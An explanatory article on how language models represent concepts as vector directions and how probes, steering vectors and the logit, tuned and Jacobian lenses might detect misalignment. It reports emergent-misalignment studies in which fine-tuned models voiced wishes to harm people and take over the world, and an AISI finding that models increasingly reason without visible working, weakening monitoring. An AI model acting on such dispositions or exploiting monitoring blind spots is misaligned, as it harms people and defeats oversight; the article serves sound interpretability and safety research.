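# Detecting and Steering Abstract Concepts in Language Models Through Token Representations

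## Tokens, vectors and concepts in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Inside the network, text is represented by vectors. These are lists of numbers, often thousands long, which can be pictured as arrows in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers have found that many of the concepts people use, such as a person's sex or the mood of a film review, correspond to directions in this space. If misalignment also has a direction, it might be possible to measure how far a model's vectors point along it and to push them the other way.

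Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers mostly look for it in what a model does and writes, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models produce before they answer. That written reasoning is becoming less useful for detecting misalignment. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

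### From a token to the next one

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a learned vector for each one as a row in a table called the embedding matrix. When the model processes "charge" in the sentence "The jury threw out the charge", it looks up that token's row, which is called its input embedding. The embedding is the same whether "charge" means a criminal accusation or the electrical charge in a battery. Older models then add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Most current models handle position later, inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

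The copied row is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at that position. Every layer of the model reads from the stream and adds to it twice. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the two additions, which in simplified notation are:

x_mid = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

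x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. At "charge", each attention head in a layer scores every position up to and including this one, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, takes their weighted sum and adds the result to the stream. Some of the information at "jury" can therefore reach the vector at "charge", which after a few layers may encode the legal sense of the word. Attention doesn't use later positions, because the model has to predict the tokens there.

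The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe each neuron, a unit in the middle of the block, as having two stored vectors. One acts as a pattern detector, and the block adds the other to the stream in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds.

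The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. That column is the token's unembedding vector. The product of the hidden state and the column, coordinate by coordinate and then summed, is the token's logit, its raw score, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes it. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

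P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

Because every block only adds to the stream, the final hidden state is the input embedding plus everything the blocks have added. A token's logit therefore splits into contributions from each attention head and feed-forward block, and researchers can examine which of them raised or lowered it. However, models rescale the vector before each block to keep training stable, typically by dividing it by a measure of its size. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so an addition in one direction slightly changes the weight of all the others. Zhang and colleagues follow the common practice of leaving this step out of their equations for clarity, so these sums are approximations unless one holds the divisor fixed.

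### A model with two dimensions

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a final hidden state with two coordinates, (0.5, 0).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.38 |
| fraud | (-1, 0) | -0.5 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| owl | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 087 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.25 |

The logit of 087, for example, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.1. The four exponentials sum to about 4.36, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column.

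Each token's probability depends on all four logits, because calculating it involves dividing by a total that includes all of them. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. For "honest" and "fraud", the difference is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, which makes "honest" about 2.7 times as likely. Subtracting the unembedding vector of "fraud" from that of "honest" gives (2, 0), and the dot product of this vector with the hidden state is also 1. The number token 087 has nothing to do with honesty in meaning, but its vector happens to lean a little to the "honest" side, so it is slightly more likely than "owl".

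### What papers mean by a token representation

Papers use "token representation" or "embedding" for three objects. The toy model contains two of them, the unembedding vectors in the table and the hidden state (0.5, 0). It omits the third, the input embedding, because the example starts after the final layer.

Papers use "embedding" inconsistently enough to cause confusion. Zhang and colleagues use "token embedding" for the row that the model copies out at the start. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, use "embedding" for the final vector that the model computes from all the preceding text, and "unembedding" for the next token's vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls that final vector a "context embedding", which is clearer.

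Input embeddings and unembedding vectors stay fixed while a model runs. They can record what the model learned about the word "fraud" in training, but only a hidden state can differ between a conversation where the model is lying and one where it is not.

### Concepts as directions

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that directions carried meaning in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". A direction that represents a concept in this way is called a concept direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this finding to the claim that models represent concepts as directions, the strength of a concept as length along its direction, and combinations of concepts as sums. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and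 447 in 2025. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

Jiang and colleagues explain mathematically why training produces directions, starting from the subtraction in the toy model. The log of the odds between two tokens equals the hidden state multiplied by the difference of their unembedding vectors. Suppose that, in texts that leave a person's sex open, the odds of "king" against "queen" are the same as those of "man" against "woman". A model that has learned these odds must get the same product from both differences for each of these texts. The two differences must then be parallel, apart from any component that does not affect these products. The odds rarely match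 so exactly in real text, so Jiang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the training problem, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, aligns the differences without that assumption.

These proofs cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, but researchers tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch, which matters for misalignment because most attempts to detect or steer it work on middle layers.

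The simplest way to find a concept direction in a model's hidden states is the difference in means, which is the average hidden state from texts with the concept minus the average from texts without it. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to detect a concept from hidden states. A probe's accuracy can depend on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues recount a study by Nanda and colleagues (2023) of a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", a probe on the fourth of seven layers was right 99% of the time. The hidden states already contained the information, but the first labels didn't fit how the model represented it. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present,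 not that the model uses it to produce its output.

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state. A steering vector is one they add to hidden states while the model runs to change its behaviour, after multiplying it by a number called the steering strength. In the toy model, adding (1, 0) with a strength of −1 moves the hidden state from (0.5, 0) to (−0.5, 0). The probability of "honest" falls from 0.38 to about 0.15, and that of "fraud" rises from 0.14 to about 0.40. Ablation removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a chosen direction. Ablating (1, 0) in the toy model leaves (0, 0), which gives all four tokens a probability of 0.25. In a real model, researchers usually intervene several layers before the end, and later computation can amplify the change, change its direction or cancel it.

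Unlike probes and differences in means, sparse autoencoders do not need someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature. The method addresses superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers label a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased the feature's activation, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

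### What it means for misalignment to be present

Bridges and owls are easy cases because each has a name and a text is either about them or not. Misalignment is abstract because no single word expresses it and it shows in many behaviours. To test for it, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) wrote 240 unfinished sentences for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, in eight categories that included deception, power-seeking, bias and self-preservation. One began with a person whose trust had been betrayed. After a model was fine-tuned (given further training) on secure code, its completion had the person end the friendship. When the same model was fine-tuned on insecure code instead, the person went after the betrayer with a gun. Neither completion contains the word "misaligned" or a similar word.

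A claim that misalignment is "present" in a model's vectors can mean three different things. It can mean that the word "misaligned" occurs in the text or that the model gives it a high probability, perhaps because the text is about car wheels. It can mean that the text is about misalignment, as a safety paper or a villain's monologue is, even if the model processing it is well behaved. Or it can mean that the model itself is disposed to act in misaligned ways, which is what people worry about. Detecting one of these does not establish another, and a detector built on texts about misalignment may well go off when a harmless model summarises a crime novel.

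*Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-4o whose activity increased in models that had become misaligned. To interpret the feature, the researchers looked for the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly, which were quotations from morally questionable characters, including a fictional schemer and wartime airmen joking about the people they had shot at. Because the feature also responds to quotations like these, its activity on a single text is weak evidence about the model's own disposition. An increase on the same neutral questions after training is stronger evidence. Adding the feature's direction to GPT-4o's activations also produced misaligned answers.

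The models in which that feature rose show emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. Schreiber and Goldstein recount that the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code, while a version trained on secure code did not. The rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse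 a directly harmful request. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it covers, and the two open models among them are also above that size. The effect is therefore real, but insecure code does not reliably produce it in the smaller models whose internals most researchers have the resources to study.

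Researchers have got around this by training better model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that others can test their methods on them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* summarises later work that replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations of extreme sports, and obtained cleaner cases of emergent misalignment across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Training a single rank-1 adapter, rather than the full model, was enough. Such an adapter leaves the model's own weights unchanged and can add only multiples of one fixed vector to the output of the matrix it is attached to.

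## What the fixed token vectors record about a concept

A model's embedding and unembedding matrices are part of its weights, so anyone who has the weights can study these matrices without running the model. If they held information about a concept such as dishonesty, developers could look for it before the model produced any text. The unembedding matrix is more promising because it acts directly on the output.

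### The direction that word pairs share

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out what it would mean for unembedding vectors to record a concept. They write the softmax formula without its denominator, as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where x is the text so far, λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y.

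In their account, a concept is anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same, such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman. Word pairs that differ only in this respect define the concept: king and queen, actor and actress. The unembedding vectors represent the concept linearly if, for every pair, subtracting the first word's vector from the second's gives a positive multiple of one direction, γ_W. The log of the odds between the two words then becomes

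log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ_W

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. A direction computed from word vectors alone can therefore serve as a probe on the final hidden state. It even has an advantage over a trained probe. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French might partly detect men, whereas the word-pair direction would not.

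Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They chose 27 concepts. Most were grammatical, such as the change from accept to accepted, and the others included country and capital, male and female, and translations between languages. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far that pair pointed along it. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as a bus and its seats.

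The estimates are noisy, partly because tokens do not always match whole words. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no vector of its own. The French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary", so the same vector represents both. The direction for male and female is also estimated from only 11 pairs.

### From reading a concept to changing it

The direction that reads a concept is not necessarily the right one to add to a hidden state. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Sex and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Suppose that a toy model gives these words the following vectors:

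| Token | Unembedding vector | Change in logit after adding (2, 0) | Change in logit after adding (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| reine | (3, 1) | 6 | 4 |

Subtracting the male word's vector from the female word's gives (2, 0) in both languages. Adding this difference to the hidden state raises "queen" by 4 relative to "king", but it also raises "roi" by 2, which shifts the model toward French. Adding (2, −2) raises "queen" by the same amount without shifting the model toward either language, because this vector is at right angles to (1, 1), the difference between English and French.

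Park and colleagues show how to get the second vector from the first:

steering direction = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. For the four toy words, its rows are (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). The inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5), and multiplying it by (2, 0) gives (2, −2).

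The formula comes from what Park and colleagues call the causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. Training doesn't determine which one to use, because multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and every hidden state by the transpose of its inverse would change the angles between the unembedding vectors but leave all the model's probabilities the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product under which separable concepts are at right angles. To estimate it, they assume that the values of two separable concepts are unrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that the word is French, for example, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption still leaves a family of possible inner products, and they use the simplest, without a principle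 for choosing it.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A probe and a steering vector behave differently when the coordinates change, though they are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues prove that no useful rule for converting one into the other works in every coordinate system. A researcher who adds a probe's weights to a hidden state has therefore chosen an inner product, perhaps without realising it.

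In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues applied their formula to the prompt "Long live the". Without the added vector, "king" was the most likely next token and "queen" was fourth. With the male-to-female vector added at a strength of 0.1, "Queen" came first, and from 0.2 upwards "queen" did. At 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five, which now included "lady" and "woman". The odds of "King" against "king" barely moved, so the vector had little effect on capitalisation. The arithmetic nearly guarantees that "queen" will rise relative to "king", because only the unembedding comes after the final hidden state. The rise of other words, such as "lady" and "woman", is better evidence that the vector carries the concept. For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" never came first at the strengths tested, but "woman" did.

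### Why training lines the pairs up

Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent aligns differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". Their proof starts from a classification problem contained in next-token prediction. In their simplified model, a text determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves the sex open. After a text that determines the sex, one word of each pair should have a probability near zero.

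Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the two words' vectors apart. Many directions would separate the "male" texts from the "female" ones, and gradient descent is known to converge to the one with the widest margin. If the hidden states are fixed, that direction depends only on the texts, so the difference between the vectors in every word pair turns towards it. Jiang and colleagues also prove that when the hidden states and unembedding vectors are trained together from suitable starting values, the differences between hidden states align with the differences between unembedding vectors. The same direction would then both read and change a concept, without needing the covariance correction.

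Their simulations, which used three to seven yes-or-no concepts, came close to this ideal, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more (1 means exactly parallel), but LLaMA-2 did not. The researchers took book passages in two languages and subtracted the model's hidden states for each passage in one language from those for the same passage in the other. The differences were more similar to the matching word-pair directions than to unrelated ones, but the similarity was much lower than in the simulations. One reason the researchers give is that abstract concepts do not necessarily lie along a single dimension.

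### The whitening objection

Using the causal inner product amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors, which means changing coordinates so that they spread out equally in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) objects to Park and colleagues' paper, and to a sequel about categories such as animals and mammals, on the grounds that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal (at right angles), regardless of meaning. When the critics reran the sequel's code with other words, they found near-right angles between joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. They got the same result with nonsense categories, one of which grouped toasters, penguins and submarines, and with an untrained unembedding matrix of random numbers.

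Even random directions are usually nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, concepts also ended up nearly orthogonal, even when they depended on each other. One reply is that joy and sadness need not be opposites in this framework, because some texts make both words more likely.

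Even if that reply is correct, we should expect nearly right angles by default, so they are very weak evidence that a model treats two concepts as independent. The objection also somewhat weakens the steering test, because adding almost any vector in so many dimensions would leave an unrelated contrast such as "King" against "king" roughly unchanged. However, it does not explain the results for the held-out word pairs, because if the vectors were random, "queen" minus "king" would have no tendency to align with "actress" minus "actor".

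### Truthfulness has no word pairs

The bigger problem for anyone interested in misalignment is that the method starts by assuming that a concept's value can be determined from a single output token. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that this assumption fails for truthfulness. For example, no single token makes the sentence "The earth is flat" untrue.

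The words "flat" and "round" cannot serve as a word pair for truth. Replacing "flat" with "round" makes "The earth is flat" true but makes "A football pitch is flat" false. Each word has the same fixed vector in both sentences, so subtracting the false word's vector from the true word's gives opposite results, which average to exactly zero.

One could subtract the vector of "dishonest" from that of "honest", or "misaligned" from "aligned", if the tokenizer keeps those words whole. The result would measure how much more likely the model is to write one word than the other, not whether it is lying. Nguyen and Leng note that a pair can be ambiguous even for simple concepts, since "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over many pairs can reduce the effect of these incidental differences, but only for a concept that has many pairs.

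Fixed token vectors fail to capture misalignment in the same way they fail to capture truthfulness. When a model fine-tuned on insecure code writes about a betrayed character fetching a gun, the token "gun" has the same vector as it does in a museum catalogue. To address this, Nguyen and Leng propose replacing word pairs with comparisons of hidden states from contrasting prompts, which requires running text through the model.

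### What the output matrix contains

Using word pairs to find a concept requires choosing the concept in advance. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, instead applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix (also called the output matrix). This method breaks a matrix into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies a vector that points along them. Each direction has a score for every token, and the top-scoring tokens are those whose logits rise most when the hidden state moves in that direction. Miyashita examined the top 20 tokens for the 30 strongest directions in three open models.

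Most of the clusters reflect the kind of text the models trained on. The strongest direction in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B corresponds mainly to punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". In Google's Gemma-2-2B, it corresponds mainly to English spelled with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century. Several of the tightest clusters in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B consist of Korean characters. A few clusters are closer to abstract concepts. One Gemma direction groups adverbs that express a judgement, including "ironically", "obviously" and "inevitably". One in GPT-OSS-120B groups "auditor" with "imperson", "sabot" and "vamp", which Miyashita suggests may encode authority, legitimacy and their subversion. That reading of a list of word fragments is generous, and nobody has shown that the direction is active when the model deceives anyone.

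Comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, matters more for detecting misalignment. In Gemma-2-2B, the clusters in the output matrix were unchanged and their tightness scores differed by less than 0.003. Instruction tuning had changed the model's behaviour by altering other parts of the network. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuning rearranged some clusters, but several containing words Miyashita considered unfit to print were present before and after. Inspecting the output matrix can therefore reveal unpleasant vocabulary that a model picked up in training but miss a large change in its behaviour.

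### Models trained with named concept vectors

A developer can also give concepts fixed vectors of their own. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this in Steerling-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens a block at a time. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and trained a classifier to label passages of the training text with them. Between the last layer and the output matrix they inserted a module that rebuilds the hidden state as a sum:

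hidden state = Σ k_c K_c + unnamed concepts + remainder

K_c is the learned vector of concept c, and k_c measures how active the concept is at this position, from 0 to 1. Because the output matrix is linear, each named concept adds exactly k_c (K_c · W_y) to the logit of token y, where W_y is that token's unembedding vector.

Multiplying K_c by the whole output matrix shows which tokens the concept promotes most. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well these tokens matched the concept's name and description, from 1 (no relationship) to 5 (an unambiguous match). Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 on a random sample of concepts. Training never directly required a match, because the labels marked only that a concept occurred somewhere in a passage, often 150 tokens or more long, and did not link it to particular words. In smaller versions of the model, the match improved mainly with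 more training text rather than more parameters.

This is the best evidence that a fixed vector can capture something broader than a contrast between two words, but the result is an average over thousands of mostly unrelated concepts, so it doesn't show how well the vectors work for the most abstract ones. The vector still captures a set of related words. Adding the vector for academic and commercial publishing promotes words to do with publishing, while subtracting it promotes "problem" and "breakpoints", which are not recognisable opposites of publishing.

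K_c is fixed, while the model computes k_c from the hidden state at each position. K_c for deception could therefore record which words tend to go with deceiving people, but only k_c, or something else in the hidden state, could show whether the model is deceiving someone now.

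## Reading concepts from a model's middle layers as words

A lens turns a hidden state, which nobody can interpret by looking at its numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A researcher can read the highest-scoring tokens and may find signs of a concept they had not thought to look for, such as deception. A probe tests only for a concept that the researcher chose beforehand.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

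The oldest of these methods is the logit lens, which *U-Space* (2026) credits to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. It applies the model's last step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. This gives the probabilities the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

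*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the earlier layers shown, the top tokens are possible continuations such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of a late hidden state survives to the end. But it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is less true the further a layer is from the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports earlier findings that the lens is unreliable in early layers, favours some tokens over others, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

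The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to fix this by learning a translation for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the next token from an early layer, but not necessarily at describing what that layer contains.

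### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) instead derived the translation from the model's own computation. They start by asking how the hidden states at the final layer would change if a hidden state at an earlier layer changed very slightly. For a small enough change, the relationship is linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the change in one number at the final layer per unit of change in one number at the earlier layer.

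They calculate the effect of each position on itself and on all later positions, and average over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix J per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues usually stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

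Suppose that a middle layer of the two-dimensional toy model stores honesty in the second coordinate, and that the later layers swap the two coordinates. J then has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the hidden state (0, −1), leaving out the rescaling, the two lenses give:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit-lens score | Probability | J-lens score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.34 | −1 | 0.08 |
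| fraud | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.55 |
| owl | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 087 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.17 |

The logit lens gives "honest" and "fraud" the same score because it measures honesty by the first coordinate, which is zero. The J-lens first maps (0, −1) to (−1, 0), so "fraud" scores much higher than "honest".

The score of a token with unembedding vector u is u · (J h). This equals (Jᵀu) · h, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged, so one can transform u instead of the hidden state h. The vector Jᵀu is the token's J-lens vector at that layer. For "fraud" it is (0, −1), the same as the hidden state in the example. The J-lens therefore provides a probe for every token in the vocabulary without labelled examples.

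### Why the averaging matters

A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with its use of the concept in that text. When a model is working out how many legs a spider has, strengthening "spider" also makes "eight" more likely. In most other texts about spiders it doesn't, so averaging across texts weakens the link to "eight" and keeps the link to "spider".

In the toy model, suppose that J is the average of the Jacobians from two texts, one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), the other with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1). The first Jacobian turns (0, −1) into (−1, −1), which lowers the score of "owl" to −1. The second turns it into (−1, 1), which raises the score of "owl" to 1, tying it with "fraud". Averaging cancels the effects on "owl" but preserves the effect on "fraud", which is the same in both texts.

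The average also covers later positions, so a high score does not mean that the model is about to write the word. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets a J-lens reading as an expectation over what the model may go on to say. In the spider example from *J-Space*, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top concept in layers 22 to 24, several layers before it shows up in the logit lens. "Spiders" would be an odd next word after "the animal that spins webs has", but the model needs the concept to work out the rest.

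### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose layers they number by percentage of depth. The answer to one prompt was "red", and the model first had to identify the planet Mars. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but returned fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards.

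Training teaches the tuned lens to predict what usually follows from a hidden state, including the results of computation that the model has not done yet. If hidden states that contain "Mars" tend to lead to "red", the tuned lens best matches the final output by predicting "red" immediately. The J-lens measures the effect of a change to the hidden state that is too small to trigger most of that further computation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the same difference more formally, saying that the J-lens comes from a linear approximation of the model itself, whereas its predecessors are methods for decoding the output.

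In a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two kinds and substantial on the others, which included arithmetic, rhyming and prompts in several languages. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing when the next token was a full stop or a line break. The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token, with the tuned lens best and the J-lens worst.

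The test probably understates the J-lens's advantage in the middle of the model. It counted a concept as recovered if it ranked highly at any layer, and concepts often remain in the hidden state until late layers, where the logit lens works too.

### Which layers are readable

None of the lenses gives sensible words in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens shows coherent concepts from about layer 38, and little except the next token from about layer 92. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", the middle layers gave "fruit", "thoughts" and "orange". The last few layers gave "edly", the rest of the word.

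The final hidden state has to produce the next token's logit directly, so the last layers turn the hidden state towards that token. All three lenses agree in these layers.

The early layers are harder to explain. At the start, a hidden state contains little more than the identity of the current token, so perhaps there are no concepts to read yet. Alternatively, the concepts are there, but one averaged matrix is too crude a summary of all the layers that follow. To test whether the model changes where the early layers end, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement did not use the J-lens, so the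 boundary is at least partly a property of the model.

However, a better lens can also read earlier layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, by Blank and colleagues, introduces the R-lens, which changes the backward calculation to limit the build-up of errors. The R-lens returns far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers than the J-lens and sometimes finds concepts that the J-lens never does. Some of the noise in early layers therefore comes from the J-lens itself.

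### The J-space

A layer has one J-lens vector for each token in the vocabulary, which is many more vectors than the hidden state has dimensions. With no restrictions, they can add up to any hidden state at all, so saying that a hidden state is a sum of J-lens vectors would mean nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, with no negative weights:

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, where every c is at least 0 and k is usually at most 25

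The J-space is the set of all such sums. The part of a hidden state that lies in the J-space is the sum nearest to that hidden state, and the remainder lies outside.

With k = 1, the toy model's J-space consists of four half-lines from the origin, one along each J-lens vector. The point in this J-space nearest to the hidden state (−1, −0.2) is (0, −0.2), on the half-line for "fraud". Its squared length is 0.04, which is under 4% of the hidden state's squared length of 1.04. The J-lens still ranks "fraud" first, because the rest of the hidden state doesn't favour any other token.

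Real hidden states look similar in this respect. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors typically improve the reconstruction of a hidden state more than random directions do. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explain. *J-Space* points out that this is a share of the variance, not of the model's dimensions or information. Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features pointing away from the J-space for the loop variable in a piece of code and the first digit of a page range in a citation.

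Several vectors can jointly represent one idea, so 25 active vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the J-lens readings at any time, counting all the middle layers together. When it read a list of animals, nearly the whole set of 80 appeared after the first few, including animals it had not reached yet, because the vectors were jointly representing the category.

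Gurnee and colleagues swapped and injected J-lens vectors and found that this part of the hidden state, despite its small share of the variance, largely determines what the model can report and how it reasons in several steps. Much routine processing bypasses it. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at many positions. The model had used the count both times, but only the question made it readable in the J-lens. The J-lens could likewise miss bad behaviour that has become routine for the model.

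### Why output words reveal intermediate concepts

It is not obvious that this should work, because the model could represent "Mars" in a middle layer in a format unrelated to how it writes the word "Mars". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who publicly reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, has suggested an explanation.

In a sentence that begins "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model processes "Jordan" before the words that determine which fact is needed, so it looks up many facts about him at once, including basketball. Later parts of the model may use "basketball" to choose a verb, to predict what a news article will mention next, or to name the sport. Since many parts of the model write and read the concept, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. Saying the word is one use of that direction, so a Jacobian averaged over many texts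 should roughly pick it out.

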